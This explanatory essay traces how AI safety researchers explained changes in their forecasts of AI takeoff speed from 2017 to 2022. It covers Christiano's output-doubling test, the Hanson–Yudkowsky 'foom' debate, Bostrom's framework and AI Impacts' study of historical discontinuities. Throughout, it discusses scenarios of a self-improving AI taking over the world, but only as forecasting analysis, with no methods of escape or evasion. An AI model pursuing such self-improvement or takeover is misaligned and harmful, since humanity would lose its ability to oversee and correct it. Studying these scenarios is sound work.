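# How AI safety researchers explained changing or keeping their views on takeoff speed, 2017–2022

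## What is AI takeoff, and what is disputed about how opinion on it changed?

In discussions of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or modest economic importance, to vastly superhuman ability or world-changing effect. Definitions differ in their details. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a short historical study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes takeoff as a passage from small to overwhelming influence in the world. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, defines the endpoint as a superintelligent system able to control the fate of civilization.

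Around 2015, many people who worked on AI risk expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. By 2022, many expected a continuous rise, though still a rapid one by ordinary standards. The reason for this shift is disputed. Researchers may have changed their forecasts, or many people who never expected a jump may have joined the field.

### What "fast" can mean

"Fast takeoff" can mean several things. Barnett (2020) collected more than ten definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people who argued for "fast" or "slow" often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Most of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one: how long takeoff lasts, how smooth it is, whether one project pulls ahead of the rest, and how much weaker AI changes the world beforehand.

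In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The measured length also depends on the starting point. Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate 100%. Someone who starts measuring only at human-level AI would find a shorter takeoff in the same series of events.

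Smoothness refers to the shape of the curve of AI progress. In a discontinuous takeoff, one system is far ahead of what earlier progress would have predicted. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the last, even if the whole rise is quick. Discontinuities are usually measured in years, so a ten-year discontinuity is an advance that would have taken ten years at the earlier rate of progress. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Davidson's model gave about three years for the climb from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A smooth takeoff might even be faster than a discontinuous one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively argues that if progress is smooth, AI helps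 to build better AI throughout the rise, whereas if there is a sudden jump, nobody seriously uses AI for this until shortly before it.

A local takeoff happens inside one project or system, which outgrows the rest of the world. In a non-local takeoff, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any single firm getting far ahead of its competitors. Whether a takeoff is local is mainly a question about power, and measuring its speed will not answer it.

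Researchers also disagree about what the world will look like just before the most powerful AI systems arrive. It might look much like the present, with some useful AI products, or weaker AI might already have transformed the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, identified this as the main disagreement in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He became the best-known defender of the gradual view, and his essay supplied the definition of slow takeoff that later writers quote most.

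### Christiano's test

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which Scott Alexander summarizes the later debate. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would already be extraordinary.

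Suppose that successive doublings take 20, 12, 7, 4, 2 and 1 years. This counts as slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts, and the seven-year doubling ends before the two-year one starts. If the doublings instead take 20, 18, 15 and 1 years, takeoff is fast, because no four-year stretch before the last year contains a doubling. The terms can be confusing, because in these invented examples the "slow" takeoff begins its one-year doubling earlier, after 45 years rather than 53. Christiano likewise expects slow takeoff to mean that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner.

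AI Impacts applied the test to historical estimates of world output, at every scale of years, and found that growth mostly passed. There were two apparent failures, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when agriculture began, with no earlier doubling inside 24,000 years, although the records for that period are sparse.

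A takeoff can count as slow and still feel like a jump to the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. The figures below assume that human output stays fixed at 100.

| Years from parity with humans | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
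| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The last row shows the first one-year doubling. Over the four years before it, total output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. So this counts as slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though AI produced about 1% of what humans did only four years before it matched human output. Bostrom would call a rise of this length moderate. A person could move from "fast" to "slow" just by adopting Christiano's definition, which is one reason to interpret apparent changes of view with care.

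### Who expected what before 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson set the terms of the takeoff debate when they argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky was of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers were the best-known proponents of discontinuous takeoff. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against him. Their posts are in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's sound effect for an AI that rapidly improves itself.

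On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", on a timescale of weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far smarter than anything else around. Ten days later he added that his argument would still hold if this increase took two years. It therefore did not depend on the one-week version that Hanson kept returning to.

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a hard takeoff was feedback. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests it, the growth compounds, and the equation changes from *y = mt* to *dy/dt = my*, whose solution is an exponential. An AI that rewrites its own thinking has similar feedback, because each improvement can make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could solve such equations for a self-improving AI. He concluded in *Hard Takeoff* only that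 the process should either peter out or explode, because it would take a finely balanced law of diminishing returns to hold it to a pace that humans could follow. He also argued that a small change in brains gave humans vastly more power than chimpanzees, and that AI may jump in the same way. At that stage he said only that this comparison "lightly suggests" a threshold.

Hanson expected a transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. But he rejected locality, the idea that one project could leave the others behind. In his view, AI gets better mostly by accumulating content, meaning many small, detailed improvements. Developers share, sell and leak these to one another, so the whole sector may grow very quickly together. He also found the feedback mathematics unpersuasive. Anyone who picks two factors that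 speed each other up and leaves out the rest can get infinite growth on paper, but real economies have dozens of such loops and usually end up with steady exponential growth.

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much depends on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and how quickly anyone could find deep insights about it. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it a million times more effective, which he judged nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight, and neither changed the other's mind.

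Bostrom came down nearer to Yudkowsky. He wrote the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level and attracted money, and to rise faster once the AI did most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might well fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's, because a "moderate" takeoff can take years.

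*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, called the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial arguments and added, "I personally don't think it holds". It objected to the assumption that one project would soon supply most of the inputs to its own improvement. Some people in the AI risk community therefore had doubts well before 2017, and they should not be counted among those who later changed their minds.

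Takeoff speed matters to safety work because it determines what researchers can leave until later. If takeoff is gradual, according to Astral Codex Ten, people will see that something enormous is under way before the danger peaks. They can test systems slightly below human level, learn from the failures and involve governments, although with so many firms and states taking part, nobody will have much control overall. If takeoff is sudden, there will be little warning, and whoever builds the first such system will need a theory of how to make it safe that was worked out in advance, without trial and error. A researcher who expects a gradual takeoff therefore has more reason to work on policy and institutions, and less reason to try to get every technical detail right in advance.

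### Two explanations of the shift

In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered readers' questions about his *80,000 Hours* podcast interview in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He was "pretty confident" that average views in the community had shifted over the previous three years, and that people now put less weight on discontinuous progress. He wrote that one possible explanation was that people had responded rationally to changes in the evidence, but he doubted that this fully explained the shift. He also warned that he might be remembering the change as larger than it was, and that the people he knew might not be typical.

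Max Daniel, replying to Garfinkel in the thread, had seen something different. He said that if views had changed consistently and significantly, it must have been mostly among people he rarely met, or more than three years earlier. He also thought some people might only be voicing in public concerns they had always had. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. These are all impressions, and they depend on whom each man talked to.

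The average opinion of a group can move in two simple ways. People can revise their own forecasts, and enough revisions in one direction will shift the average. The membership can also change, with people who expect a gradual takeoff joining or people who expect a jump leaving, while everyone keeps their original view. This second account is the compositional explanation. Both can happen at once, and both produce the same movement in a survey that asks a fresh sample of the field each time. Daniel's suggestion about people speaking up is a variant in which only the public conversation changes, while people's views and the membership stay the same.

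Dated statements from a named person can show whether that person changed their mind, which an average cannot. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2016 that she expected a sudden jump and in 2019 that she no longer did. She was in the field at both dates, so people joining or leaving it can't explain the difference. Her case would refute the claim that no one changed their mind, but it would fall well short of showing that changed minds caused most of the shift in average opinion. A colleague who was in the field throughout and kept the same view would be evidence against that explanation.

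The date of a change in view matters because Christiano published his essay on 24 February 2018, so it cannot have influenced anyone who had changed their mind before then. It also matters that people are describing their own views, preferably soon after the change. Garfinkel was looking back only about three years and was already "a bit fuzzy" about what his views had been.

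## What did Christiano and AI Impacts argue against a sudden jump?

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and *Will AI see sudden progress?* by Katja Grace of AI Impacts both appeared on 24 February 2018, and people often cite them when they explain a change of forecast. Grace (2018) introduced a collection of the reasons she had heard for expecting discontinuous progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. She noted that Christiano had basically the same idea at the same time. She was disappointed that so few people in the debate had changed anyone else's mind, and she hoped that a written list would help, since much of the evidence seemed to exist only in private conversations.

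Christiano and Grace both made the case for gradual takeoff, and neither reported a change of mind. Christiano said he expected slow takeoff and explained why. Grace said she found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, though she suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave local takeoff a substantial probability.

### Christiano's core case

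Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. He also argues that this slightly worse version would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims are right, incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed. In the fast takeoff he argues against, annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

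People mostly disagree about the claim about effects, since almost every invention has a clumsier predecessor and the claim about order is therefore hard to dispute. An aeroplane that is slightly too heavy to take off may differ only slightly from one that flies, but it is useless for travel. Christiano expects AI to be different, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. A government could apply the same reasoning to weapons.

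Christiano thought this basic argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be largely persuaded of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be discontinuous. Much of the essay therefore goes through the reasons people give for treating AI as an exception. Yudkowsky later worked through the essay section by section and rejected nearly all of Christiano's replies to those reasons, and the two then debated it at length (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

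### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden jump. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. If a nearly finished AGI were to the finished one as a chimpanzee is to a human, it would be almost useless. A worse version would still come first, but it would change very little.

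Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now do so well. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. The abilities it does need overlap with these a little, and humans would never have evolved without that overlap. But the overlap is small enough that there could easily be simple changes that selection had never favoured but that would make chimpanzees much better at designing tools or building up knowledge.

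Natural selection also has limits that a team of engineers does not. It cannot favour a skill because the skill will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It acts mostly on individuals, whereas human intelligence mostly benefits groups, and a person who passes knowledge on to the next generation gains almost nothing from doing so. Selection pressures also shift when a creature or its surroundings change, so a skill that selection had not favoured can quickly become valuable.

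Christiano thinks nothing like this will happen to AI development as a whole, though he grants that something similar often happens within a single training run. Most developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce a network's errors, and the skills it rewards can change partway through. But developers across the field will keep judging their systems by usefulness. His general rule is that a process improves smoothly on the measure it optimizes and can change very abruptly on any other. Progress in usefulness should therefore be fairly smooth, and the AI that corresponds to a chimpanzee will look nothing like one. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world of 2018.

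He also argued that the prior probability of this story limits how much anyone should learn from the chimpanzee comparison. The algebra is short. Let J be the hypothesis that intelligence is inherently jumpy, and let S be the hypothesis that it improves smoothly for anyone who aims at it. Let p be the probability, if S is true, that evolution was aiming at something else and so produced a large gap anyway. The gap then has a probability of at least p under S and at most 1 under J, so

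P(gap | J) / P(gap | S) ≤ 1/p

If p is one half, the gap can at most double the odds on J. Someone who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) could reach at most 33% (1 to 2). The bound is correct, but it depends entirely on p. Someone who finds the story about evolution contrived might set p at 5%, and the same evidence could then take them from 20% to as high as 83%.

Differences among humans are harder for this reply to explain. All humans share nearly the same evolutionary history, so a change in what evolution selected for cannot easily explain why one person devises new theories in physics and another does not. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which Grace introduced, raises this problem in its brain scaling entry. Brain size appears to correlate with intelligence among humans, and differences in intelligence seem, anecdotally, to go with large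 differences in some important abilities. If slightly larger brains make that much difference, a company that triples its hardware might get an enormous improvement.

AI Impacts answered that evolution was not optimizing for theoretical physics within the human species either, so large differences in that skill are compatible with Christiano's rule. It also argued that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should discover this early and already be using extremely large amounts of hardware by the time they get near AGI. There would be a jump only if the opportunity for such gains appeared suddenly.

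The hardware argument is the stronger of these, but it assumes that developers can see the gains from extra hardware at the levels of ability they reach first. If extra hardware did little below some level and a great deal above it, nobody would have a reason to buy it in advance. AI Impacts judged the brain-scaling argument weak but left it open. It still wanted to know how brain size relates quantitatively to particular skills, and how much of the human advantage over apes comes from better individual minds rather than from sharing inventions across a population.

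Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He asked why no other animal has culture nearly as advanced as ours. Christiano's reply works only if culture would have helped chimpanzees and natural selection failed to favor it. Ngo gave a 45% chance that this is the main explanation, a 40% chance that advanced culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human, and a 15% chance that it is too complex for an animal without those abilities to acquire. He stressed that these were very rough estimates. If either alternative is right, advanced culture was not an easy improvement that evolution missed, and AI developers might see the same abrupt change.

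There is a mathematical reason to think culture might become useful quite suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the chain of people passing it on averages 1/(1 − f) people, counting the first. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable. On the other hand, Ngo thought a few thousand years of strong artificial selection might well give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, so he took Christiano's explanation seriously.

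He was more doubtful that developers would avoid oversights of their own. He put only a 30% probability on the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. The field had dismissed the potential of neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, and another important idea could be neglected in the same way. Developers may also be unable to optimize for usefulness directly. They might train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills generalize, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Like evolution, they would then be optimizing for something other than usefulness.

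A commenter replied that the argument depends on what is being optimized for, not on the optimizer's skill, so even if humans were as poor at optimization as evolution, they would still get smooth progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness. Ngo answered with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. He thought Christiano would expect a much smoother rise than the one in human history, while he leaned slightly towards expecting a fairly similar one. Much of the disagreement about chimpanzees comes down to guesses about how such an experiment would turn out.

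A later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. In evolution, each brain starts learning from scratch, and its knowledge disappears when it dies. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Developers do not train AI by repeatedly deleting everything it has learned, so a new system has no comparable waste to suddenly overcome. This would explain the human leap without implying a similar one for AI, but it would not explain the differences among living humans.

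### Other routes to a jump

Christiano doubted that AGI needs one missing insight, a "secret sauce" without which a system can do little. He argued that this pattern is not common in the history of technology, and that the closest analogies to AGI are earlier AI applications, which depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed for their best historical examples, and Yudkowsky later supplied several. AI Impacts considered a similar argument, that intelligence might be conceptually so simple that someone could find it in a single step, since evolution found it relatively quickly. It replied that society has invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. For the argument to hold, intelligence would have to be exceptionally simple, and simple inventions would have to cause more jumps than anyone has noticed. AI Impacts added that deep learning might already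 be the simple idea, in which case what remains is mostly getting enough hardware, which people have traditionally expected to bring continuous progress.

The universality argument says that above some threshold, a system can keep learning on its own until it can do almost anything. Christiano thought that if universality is incredibly helpful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speeds to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak. This differs from picturing early AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks each year, where the system crosses the threshold only when the handicap disappears. He believed that developers could already have built universal systems in 2018 if they had tried, but that the systems would have been really slow and universality was not important to performance. He did not defend the claim about 2018 in the essay, and his case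 did not depend on it. He also considered the idea that understanding tends to "click", going from very little to nearly everything, and said that he didn't yet understand the argument.

Today's AI takes a long time to put to use and a very powerful AI might spread almost at once, but Christiano expects systems in between that take an intermediate length of time. AI Impacts considered a related fact, that a developer that has built one AGI can cheaply make many copies. This is true of all software, and it does not usually cause a jump, because a new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse. A new audio player might run on a huge number of machines, but each already had an audio player. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but AI Impacts could not see how it would create one.

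A similar argument is that the developer who finally succeeds in training a powerful AI should have enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies immediately, because searching for a good design takes more computing power than training a system, and training takes more than running it. Christiano replied that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. AI Impacts agreed with him for much the same reason, but thought it was more likely to have failed to understand a stronger version of this argument than of the others.

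Yudkowsky's 2008 case centred on recursive self-improvement. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The two discussed this at length in 2021. Christiano expected that AI would at some point make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI research. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so its abilities would be doubling in about a year at that point. He saw no reason why it would first overtake them when its abilities were doubling every ten seconds.

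Progress of this kind, called hyperbolic growth, is faster than exponential. The simplest equation for it is *dy/dt = ky²*. Its solution, *y = 1/(k(T − t))*, reaches infinity at time *T*, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and all the rest finish within 24 months of the start. Christiano's essay predicts hyperbolic growth, so he and Yudkowsky agree that AI could eventually improve at an extraordinary speed. They disagree about whether there will first be a period of slower doublings, during which people could see what was happening and respond.

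Christiano also expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, so he doubted that one project could get far ahead as cheaply as past projects had. In 2021 he cited AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind mastered the board game Go, as an example of what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the records. He thought even that jump was worth only a few years of progress. He also rejected the idea that output will leap when the last humans leave a process. He argued that they will contribute only modestly by then, so removing them will not suddenly remove a bottleneck.

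Christiano denied that several weak arguments for a sudden jump could add up to a strong one, because he thought each was perfectly consistent with continuous, accelerating growth and so did nothing to undermine it. This seems too strong, since evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still favour one of them. His own bound on the chimpanzee argument allows for that possibility.

Christiano was less certain than this suggests. He later put the probability of fast takeoff, as defined by his own test of how world output doubles, at about 30%, and gave perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported about one in three, a figure he had not known until he talked to Christiano.

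Christiano had first said his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed out the two apparent exceptions that AI Impacts had found in estimates of world output, he said he had been wrong, though he remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and one day became willing. He said his view would also move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

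### AI Impacts' two steps

AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It first asked how likely a large discontinuity would be if nothing specific were known about AGI, then whether AGI has special features that make one more likely.

AI Impacts said that advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seemed to be rare on measures that people naturally care about. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. It left out measures that go from zero to something for the first time, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first scooter made is technically an infinite jump but not an interesting one.

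For the second step, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AGI is an exception. Each entry gives the argument, objections and a verdict, and most describe evidence that would change the verdict. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, but it called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

Christiano's replies do not cover several of these arguments. One is that steady technical progress can still cross a threshold in value, as when gradually improving boats can suddenly reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an invented example. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the much better gun would also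 cost much more. AI Impacts warned that this argument was theoretical and that it did not know how well the evidence supported it.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that a system has to match humans at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then it will be far better at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road may be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that technology usually helps humans before it replaces them, as when drivers use computers to navigate. But this doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver cannot use a computer's reaction speed.

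A third entry concerns AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned several board games with a single system. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity. It said that if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had been working to improve, it would expect jumps near AGI more strongly, and by more than the change in the base rate alone would suggest.

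AI Impacts starts from a very low base rate for sudden jumps, so it accepts an argument for a jump in AGI only if there is a strong reason to think AGI would be different. If jumps are more common than it assumed, weaker arguments would be enough.

### The historical investigation

AI Impacts was already trying to measure that base rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began as a search for past cases and grew until its last major update in April 2020. The main authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. The suggestions came from questions they asked on Facebook and Quora, from people hoping for a cash reward, and from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then chose measures of progress they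 could find data for.

For each new data point, they asked how far it was ahead of the earlier trend:

size in years = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At the earlier rate, the increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses growth rates instead of fixed yearly amounts. The researchers called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years. They called it "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, because a surprising data point means little when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

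Grace (2020) summarized the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*. The investigation covered 37 trends according to the start of her post, or 38 according to its summary and the project's main page. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and five more produced robust ones worth between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of a trend, but those trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable. The ten largest clear cases are below, with sizes from the main page.

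| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
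| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

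Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power whether the earlier trend was exponential or a straight line, but the size of the jump in years of earlier progress depends heavily on which trend is assumed. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the earlier trend was exponential, explosive power had been doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. These figures are rounded, and AI Impacts' own calculation gives about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend was a straight line, the first nuclear weapons were some three million years ahead of it.

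Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump also depends on the measure. The Manhattan Project spent roughly $23 billion at 2018 prices to build the first ones, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though its evidence was weak. This fits its argument about guns, because a technical measure jumped while value for money may not have. But cost is probably not the most important measure for judging whether one group could overpower the rest of the world.

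Grace pointed to several features that might explain this jump. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work. By the time scientists understood that they were possible, it was already worth making an enormous effort to build them. The two sides' disagreement is more or less about whether AGI shares these features.

### Why the results can support either side

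Large, robust discontinuities occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a jump in AI in any given 20-year period looks very unlikely, with a chance of about 2%. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and 32% of the trends had at least one. The 14% figure is more relevant for someone who thinks of AGI as a particular level of ability and asks how likely it is to arrive in a jump.

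Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, though "still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that there were few, but later found many in places where she wasn't especially looking for them. Her more systematic method also picked up cases that did not look remarkable on a graph. She raised her estimate of the base rate, but did not say that she had changed her forecast of AI takeoff. Anyone who relied on AI Impacts before April 2020 would have seen a lower estimate.

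Other patterns in the data partly support Christiano. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This roughly fits his rule, since a single feature is often not what people are mainly trying to improve. But Grace listed as an open question whether trends become smoother when people put more effort directly into them. The events are also not fully independent, since four of the ten concern the speed of getting something across the Atlantic.

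The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress in aeroplane speed could still produce a jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later, so it would not have been far ahead of the trend if it could have made the crossing. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. They then crossed at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI could produce a similar jump if it improved steadily at many tasks but had little effect until it also became reliable enough to work alone. Christiano would reply that people will find plenty of profitable uses for it before then.

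Progress also tended to be faster after a discontinuity. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a warning sign of faster progress.

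The *Great Eastern* raises a problem for any forecast based on extrapolation, because the size of the jump depends on the curve chosen. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which was closer to how British warships had been growing in size. Christiano expects AI to produce hyperbolic growth, so an advance that looks discontinuous to someone extrapolating an exponential might look almost normal to him.

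The sample is also biased, as AI Impacts acknowledged. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their figures are at best a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar technologies. A separate count of 50 technologies found 12 with big discontinuities, about a third of which were expected to prove large and robust. That is 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%, and a reply to the count suggested that even 8% might be too high. AI Impacts may also have undercounted jumps somewhat, because it studied some trends over fairly short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

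Even a perfect sample of past technologies might be a poor guide to AI. Ngo pointed out that people who build bridges design most of the details themselves, whereas machine-learning researchers leave most of the design to an automatic training process that uses a great deal of computing power. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, he thought it would be better to compare AI with fields that depend on some other rapidly cheapening resource, such as DNA sequencing. If computing power can substitute for new ideas, its steady growth will smooth out the irregular arrival of ideas. But if ideas multiply what computing power can do, an idea that comes late will be applied to far more of it and could cause a much bigger jump. Ngo was very uncertain, but his best guess was that computing power used to substitute for ideas in AI, and that ideas might now multiply its effect.

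The investigation included only two trends from AI, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network famous for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but the competition it won had been running for just two years, so there was little earlier progress to compare it with.

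## Who said these arguments moved them toward gradual takeoff?

Rohin Shah has left the fullest record of how Christiano's and Grace's February 2018 pieces moved him toward gradual takeoff. He had begun working on AI safety in 2017, so he was still fairly new to the field when they were published. Several readers of Christiano's post gave shorter accounts of a change, though for some of them it was largely a change in what they took "slow takeoff" to mean.

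### Rohin Shah

Shah made his clearest statement in late 2019, when LessWrong users were nominating posts for a vote on the best of 2018. He nominated Christiano's post and wrote that it had moved him "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", but "from a position of ignorance". He also wanted to nominate AI Impacts' piece, but thought nobody had posted it on the site. After another user sent him the link, apparently on 2 December, he nominated it under Grace's post in the same words.

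He credited both pieces equally and named no single argument, so it is impossible to tell which piece influenced him more. He may have been persuaded by Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee comparison, by AI Impacts' claim that large jumps are rare, or just by the number of arguments for a jump that both had found weak.

Shah did not say that he had ever expected a sudden jump, which limits what his case can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two pieces should multiply anyone's odds on continuous takeoff by four. A newcomer who starts undecided, at 50%, ends at 80%. Someone who starts at 10% ends at about 31% and still expects a jump, even if both respond reasonably to the same arguments. Shah changed his forecast while he was in the field, but he is not an example of a convinced believer in a sudden jump who gave up that view.

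A comment from earlier in 2019 probably shows him partway through. That April a LessWrong user asked for *any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*. One person who answered, apparently Shah, basically believed the arguments for continuous takeoff. He had not fully adopted their conclusion, because he knew that many people still expected a fast takeoff, but it surprised him that he had seen no response in over a year. (A later reply in the thread warned that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were short of time, and that nobody should take their silence for agreement.)

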